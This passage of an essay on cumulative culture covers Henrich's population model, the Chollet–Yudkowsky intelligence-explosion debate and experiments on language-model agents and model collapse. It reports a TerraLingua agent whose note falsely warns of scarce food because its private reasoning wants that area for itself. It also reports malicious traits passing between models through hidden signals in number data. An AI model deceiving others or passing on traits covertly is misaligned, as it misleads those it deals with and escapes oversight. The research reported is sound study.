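These groups were tiny, but that is less of a problem because the formula uses the logarithm of *N*. In the formula, going from one teacher to five has the same effect as going from 800 people to 4,000. The experiments can't show whether that holds for real populations. The image editors also combined ideas from several teachers, whereas learners in Henrich's model copy only the best one.

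The evidence from real societies is mixed. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tools, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But Tikopia, with 1,500 people, had more kinds than the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000. Several studies of hunter-gatherers, whose way of life is closer to that of the Tasmanians, have found no link between population size and tool complexity. The risk of running out of food seems to predict complexity better.

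Critics also doubt that everyone in such societies can find and copy the best expert, since many people learn crafts from their parents. Henrich had anticipated this objection. In his formula, if people copy the expert only some of the time and their parents otherwise, the gain or loss of skill is slower but not reversed.

The Tasmanian evidence is open to other readings. People probably used bone tools to make warm clothes, so the loss of both may count as one loss. Tasmanians also seem to have stopped eating fish, but one archaeologist suggests that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Others think simpler equipment suited the cold maritime climate. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, which has a similar climate, had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. His model can explain the difference, because the Fuegians were more numerous and stayed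 in contact with larger groups to the north, but the two places also differ in many other ways.

Henrich hoped that experiments would measure *a* and *b* for real tools. Without those measurements, the model can fit almost any pattern of gains and losses. The model shows that group size could matter a great deal, but not that it explains what happened in Tasmania. The broader claim that people rely on inherited knowledge doesn't depend on the Tasmanian case.

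### The argument that no single mind is powerful

Chollet applied this broader claim to machines in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is very fast self-improvement in which each AI designs a better one. Chollet argued that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, tools and institutions. He thought a clever person who grew up alone in a jungle would achieve very little. A superhuman brain in a human body, he argued, would probably achieve no more than a clever person does today. He also argued that if brains alone gave people power, those with the highest IQs would already have far more of it than they do. He expected civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI, but did not expect any single AI to build a better one by itself.

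The economist Robin Hanson had taken a similar position against Yudkowsky in late 2008, in the blog exchange known as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for an AI suddenly becoming far more capable. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, so it should improve through many small advances. He also reads the research on human origins as showing that several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear change in its basic design, made language and culture possible.

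In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky asks why Chollet's argument wouldn't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings and on one another, but a better brain still enabled humans to reach the Moon. In *Surprised by Brains*, a 2008 post from the debate with Hanson, he imagines two observers arguing about early humans before any civilisation exists. One expects ideas to accumulate among humans without chimpanzees taking part, because explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution would justify. The finding that apes learned almost nothing by watching supports this prediction.

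Yudkowsky also denies that the record of human geniuses sets a limit for machines. Einstein's brain had the same basic design as everyone else's and wasn't a hundred times larger, so we can learn little from his life about a mind that differs from ours that much. Yudkowsky compares children who grow up without human company and never learn to speak to the brain's visual area, which doesn't develop well without input from the eyes. Human brains evolved where light and parents were reliably present, so they could come to depend on both. A child's need for company therefore doesn't show how much of her intelligence comes from outside.

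### What two famous games show

Yudkowsky's main example of a mind that managed without culture is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go in 2017 only by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries, which shows that a single system can outdo a civilisation's knowledge of at least one subject. But the program played 4.9 million games in those three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It could replace other people's experience with its own because a computer can play Go quickly and score each game perfectly. Most of what a civilisation knows, including how to prepare nardoo, came from slower and less certain tests.

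His other example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online and voted on them. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine inefficiently. That may be true of voting, but Kasparov had learned from the same chess books as his opponents. In Henrich's terms, he was the expert others should copy, and culture benefits from large groups because they contain such people.

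Yudkowsky also disputes Chollet's claim that brains have never been a significant bottleneck in AI research. He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, progress might be 50 times faster, since they would still have to wait for their computers. By Amdahl's law, this guess implies that only about 2% of research time now goes on things that faster thinking couldn't speed up. That seems low, since training a large model takes weeks or months of computing. But even if the figure were 20%, research would go nearly five times as fast, so brains would still be a significant bottleneck.

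### Which conclusion the evidence supports

Henrich's formula helps show what each side gets right, because a better brain can have the same effect as a larger group. The copying loss *a* depends on the learner as well as the skill. With *b* at 1, reducing *a* from 6 to 5 lowers the break-even group size from 227 people to about 83. If *a* were below 0.577, one learner per generation would be enough. The model therefore can't support Chollet's conclusion that no single mind could be powerful. It describes learners who lose a lot in copying, whereas a computer can copy a file or a network's weights without loss.

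The formula also weakens Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees. Suppose two species both live in groups of 150. If *a* is 5.7 for one and 5.5 for the other, the first loses about 0.1 each generation and the second gains about 0.1. After a thousand generations, the second would have a rich culture, as long as *a* stayed the same, and the first would have none. A small difference between brains can lead to a huge difference in what two species achieve, as Hanson's account of modest improvements requires. We can't infer from the Moon landings that human brains are vastly better than chimpanzee brains, or that a machine slightly better than us would surpass us by as much as we surpass chimpanzees.

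A machine would pull that far ahead if there were another threshold like the one that started cumulative culture. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, doubts there is one. He argues that going from no understanding of evolution to modern biology can happen only once, and that later refinements can't match it. Yudkowsky gives a possible answer in his reply to Chollet, where he points out that someone in 1517 couldn't have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. We may be just as unable to recognise what we have yet to discover. But people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as people in 2017, so the example supports Chollet's view that accumulated knowledge makes the difference.

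Human brains are about three times the size of other great apes' brains. Brains and culture probably improved each other. Once there was a lot worth learning, people who learned well had more surviving children, and their descendants could maintain a richer culture. There may therefore be no simple answer to whether the brain or the culture came first.

Other people infer from the same evidence that a machine trained on the cultural record inherits its benefits. Yudkowsky suggests this himself when he asks why an AI couldn't "eat the Internet" and notes that the original AlphaGo started from stored human games. The evidence supports this inference better than the other two. If knowledge from others makes a person capable, a machine that can absorb more of it than anyone could read in a lifetime should gain a great deal, and language models have become broadly capable in this way. They start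 with much of what Chollet said a newborn lacks, though he imagined a superhuman AI arriving in the world like a newborn. Farrell and colleagues also draw on people's dependence on culture when they call large models a cultural technology, but they conclude that such models don't think.

But the inheritance is incomplete, because people write down only part of what they know. Henrich observes that even someone watching an expert gets incomplete information and has to reconstruct the rest. Readers usually get less. In 1861, a machine that had read every book in Melbourne probably wouldn't have known how to prepare nardoo safely either, because the people who knew how taught one another by showing.

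## Whether machines can have a culture of their own

To have a culture of their own, and not just a share of ours, machines would have to learn from one another and add to what they learned, as the bakers in a village do. Levin Brinkmann and colleagues used "machine culture" more broadly in 2023, for any culture that machines generate or mediate. Machine culture in that sense already exists, since recommendation programs influence which songs become popular. The remaining question is whether a population of machines could have a culture in the narrower sense.

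The bakers make bread in different ways (variation), and they pick up methods from their neighbours (learning from others). People copy the methods that produce better loaves (selection). Eventually somebody works out a recipe that needs the hotter oven an earlier baker designed, which makes the culture cumulative.

Researchers disagree about how much selection a culture needs. Jansson contrasts theories in which people choose what to copy with cultural attraction theory, in which they reconstruct what they hear and tend to arrive at similar versions. Under attraction theory, a tradition could be stable with little selection, but it is hard to see how it would keep improving.

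### Groups of models that agree on a letter

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether copies of a language model would settle on a shared convention in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025. In the main version of the experiment, software repeatedly paired two of 24 agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. If they chose the same letter, each gained 100 points, and if not, each lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters but didn't mention a wider group, and nothing rewarded the group for agreeing.

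Two agents choosing at random would match one time in ten. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by about the 15th round. The fourth model took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed on a letter. Different runs ended on different letters, though groups settled on some letters more often than others.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this preference in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. Agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, which is consistent with chance, but 56.3% of the time in their third. An unbiased agent that had failed once with each letter would return to the first one equally often, whichever letter it was. These agents went back to M 85% of the time after failing with M and then Q, but went back to Q only 45% of the time after failing with Q and then M.

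They call this a collective bias because an agent tested alone at the start doesn't show it. But the lopsided response comes from the individual model, and a tester could find it by giving a single agent the same histories. The group produces those histories and then amplifies the bias.

Agents that always used the other letter could also overturn a convention. The researchers added such agents and measured what share of the group they had to make up to convert everyone else. It ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In a comparable experiment with people, it was about 25%.

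In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) suggest that the agents were repeating material from their training data, since researchers have written about such games for decades. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

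Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models they questioned all assumed they had a single partner. If every agent had kept its first successful letter, as would make sense with a single partner, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. Knowing the theory also doesn't tell an agent which letter will win, nor does it explain why a few agents that never switch letters can reverse the result.

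The reply is convincing about the particular letter, which the agents settled on among themselves, but less so about the general habit of matching a partner, which they could well have learned from text. The game also can't test for improvement, because one letter is as good as another.

### TerraLingua

The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) have more to gain from one another. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin put 20 of them, all running the same DeepSeek model, on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Agents use up energy, find food, and die when their energy runs out or after 100 steps. They can give or steal energy, produce offspring and send messages. They can also leave written notes that others can read, rewrite or destroy, and these may outlast the agents who wrote them. Each run ended after 3,000 steps or when all the agents had died.

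The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each. They used Claude models to rate how novel each note was and to work out which earlier notes had influenced it. A separate complexity score combined measures of vocabulary, grammar and predictability. The table gives averages for four of the versions.

| Version | Length of run (steps) | Notes per agent | Share of notes rated highly novel | Complexity |
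|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (scarce food, short memory) | 1,671 | 5.3 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Nobody can read the notes | 2,251 | 3.3 | 0.12% | 0.60 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.7 | 1.06% | 0.63 |

Agents told to be creative wrote a great deal, neglected to look for food and soon died out. In one standard run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to rules for sharing energy, and finally to a master plan that drew on other agents' food maps. But one agent left a note warning that food was scarce in the south, and its private reasoning shows that it wanted the south to itself.

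The longest chain of notes, each influenced by the one before, averaged 175 links in the standard version and 102 with plentiful food. *TerraLingua* takes this as a sign that the well-fed agents rarely built on earlier work, but the standard runs lasted four times as long. The well-fed agents' chains actually grew faster, at about 0.24 links per step compared with 0.10 in the standard version. Chains were inevitably short when nobody could read the notes.

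A long chain also doesn't show that the notes got better. The complexity score measures how a note is written, so an elaborate plan could score well even if it didn't help any agent get food. Later agents did use one agent's path markers to navigate and gather food. Yet the populations that couldn't read notes lasted a third longer than the standard ones. The researchers think this is probably because agents that couldn't read notes had less to process, and with five runs of each version, the difference could partly be chance. Still, a population whose inherited knowledge was improving should have some advantage over one that inherits nothing, and this experiment didn't find a survival advantage.

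### Traits that pass through numbers

Models can also learn from one another through training, which changes their weights. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number or punctuation, then trained a "student" model on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

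Students picked up harmful traits too. Another teacher had become generally malicious after training on insecure computer code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but about 10% of its student's answers to harmless questions were still malicious, roughly ten times the rate in the comparison models.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher and a student model each start with two weights, both zero, and each model's output on number lists is the sum of its weights. Training the teacher to favour owls raises its first weight to 1, so its output on number lists also rises to 1. The student can match that output by raising either weight, and ordinary training raises both equally, to 0.5. The student has now moved halfway towards the teacher's preference for owls, although it trained only on number lists. If the student had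 started as a different network, its first weight might have had nothing to do with owls.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this for small training steps. In their experiments, traits passed on only when teacher and student started from the same or closely matched networks, and not when a model just read the numbers in its prompt. Nature Asia adds that the researchers consider traits such as a favourite animal simplistic and don't know whether more complex ones would pass on in the same way.

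The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open models, which researchers can train however they like. They found the effect only with LoRA, a method that uses less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It could also depend on the opening instruction used in training. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the testers kept that instruction and 13% when they removed it, compared with 9% before training. These results don't contradict the proof, which guarantees a step in the teacher's direction but not one large enough to notice.

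This is learning from others only in a limited sense. The student model doesn't choose what to copy, and the trait passes only between closely related models. That makes it more like heredity than culture, which people can learn from strangers.

### Copying without choosing

Repeated copying can also destroy variety. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the general pattern, known as model collapse, in which rare events vanish and the model's behaviour narrows.

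When models learn from other models' output, rare topics disappear partly by chance. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain craft, and each generation of models learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the craft is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the craft is missing, later generations cannot recover it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes two other sources of error: a network may be unable to represent its data exactly, and training may not find the best fit. The review calls collapse inevitable when models train only on model output, but says that enough real data can prevent it.

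How much error builds up over generations depends on whether new text replaces the old or is added to it. In a simple statistical model that Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed in 2024, replacing the data adds the same amount of error each time, so the error after ten generations is ten times the error after one. If the old data are kept, the tenth batch is a tenth of the total and adds a hundredth as much error as the first. The total error, relative to the first generation's, is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64.

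Keeping old data isn't a complete solution, since *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that it works only under certain mathematical conditions. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model whose error levels off at 1.64 times the original could count as collapsed, even though its output never degenerates into nonsense.

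Human learners also lose skill when they copy others, and in Henrich's model they make up for it by copying the best expert. Developers can do something similar by keeping only the model outputs that pass a check. But according to *SynthSentry* (2026), such remedies assume that somebody controls the training, knows which model wrote the data or has the right answers. So people do much of the selecting for now.

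### Traffic between people and machines

People have learned from machines as well. Go professionals used to avoid invading a corner early in the game because it let the opponent build strength facing the centre. AlphaGo's successors did it often, and professionals took it up. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to estimate how each move affected the chance of winning. The professionals' decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo. They also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these new moves got better over time. A program's ratings will favour people who imitate programs, but the ratings are a reasonable measure of skill because the programs win.

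People don't always keep what they learn from a machine. In 2022 Brinkmann and colleagues ran chains in which each participant saw the previous one's solution to a planning problem. When a program took one of the places, the next person did better, but later participants soon lost the gain. Go players may have kept what they learned because they can consult a program every day.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) call AI both a mirror and an engine of culture, because the models that researchers use to measure culture now also help to produce it. They argue that this makes culture harder to predict. A model trained on last year's political arguments may describe them well, but if campaigners use it to write this year's, it changes the arguments it was supposed to forecast.

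### Whose culture models carry

Surveys suggest the influence is uneven. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues put questions from an international survey of values to five OpenAI models and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. The models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer like someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's in 71% to 81% of cases.

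Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* that models match no human culture. They gave American and Chinese models, in both English and Chinese, eight tasks on which psychologists have found differences between Americans and East Asians. For example, when asked which two of "seagull", "sky" and "dog" belong together, East Asians are more likely than Americans to pair the seagull with the sky rather than with the dog. The American model preferred such pairings more strongly than the Chinese model did, and the Chinese model made more of them in English than in Chinese. Both results are the reverse of what the human research would predict.

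When Hu and colleagues asked the Chinese model in English how often it would ideally feel calm and similar emotions, it gave the highest rating every time. They attribute this to training that rewards the assistant for being relentlessly positive, and they call the whole pattern "machine culture".

The results are good evidence against treating a model as a typical citizen of the country that built it, but weaker evidence that models have a culture of their own. The study tested only one set of models from each country and took its human results from earlier research. It also treats a mismatch between how a model draws pictures and how it describes them as a sign of incoherence, although separate networks did the drawing and the describing. The most important limitation is that the models answered alone and learned nothing from one another. The study shows habits that came from training,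 but a culture also needs a way for its members to pass habits on.

### Borrowed norms and nothing at stake

A critic could accept all these findings and still say that the agents are imitating human culture. On this view, *TerraLingua*'s agents share energy and issue manifestos because people have written about sharing and manifestos. The critic could add that the agents have nothing to lose, because points in the naming game are numbers in a prompt, and when a *TerraLingua* agent dies, the network that ran it is unchanged and still runs the others.

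Borrowing norms doesn't by itself disqualify machines from having a culture of their own, since every human child borrows norms too. But the group must add something that its members didn't bring with them. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a completely new game or controlling what the models learn in training. An experimenter could combine this with *TerraLingua*'s short lives and lasting notes. The world would have invented rules, such as one that makes plants safe to eat only after an unfamiliar series of steps, and a program would score each generation by how much food it obtained.

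If the agents had cumulative culture, newcomers with notes from the 50th generation should do better than those with notes from the fifth, or with equally long notes about some other world. The newcomers with the 50th generation's notes should also beat a single long-lived agent that had the same amount of computing and kept its own notes. Otherwise keeping notes would explain the improvement without any contribution from the population.

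The lack of a stake matters more for norms than for recipes. A recipe works whether or not the cook cares about it, but people keep norms going partly by minding when others break them. Experimenters could start several populations from identical networks and let agents use their own energy to punish others, without suggesting that they should. If one population came to punish hoarding and another trespassing, and agents moved between them took up the local rule even when enforcing it left them with less food, they would be upholding norms of their own. The difference couldn't come from human text, because both populations had learned from the same text. Someone who thinks that having a stake requires feelings would still not be satisfied.
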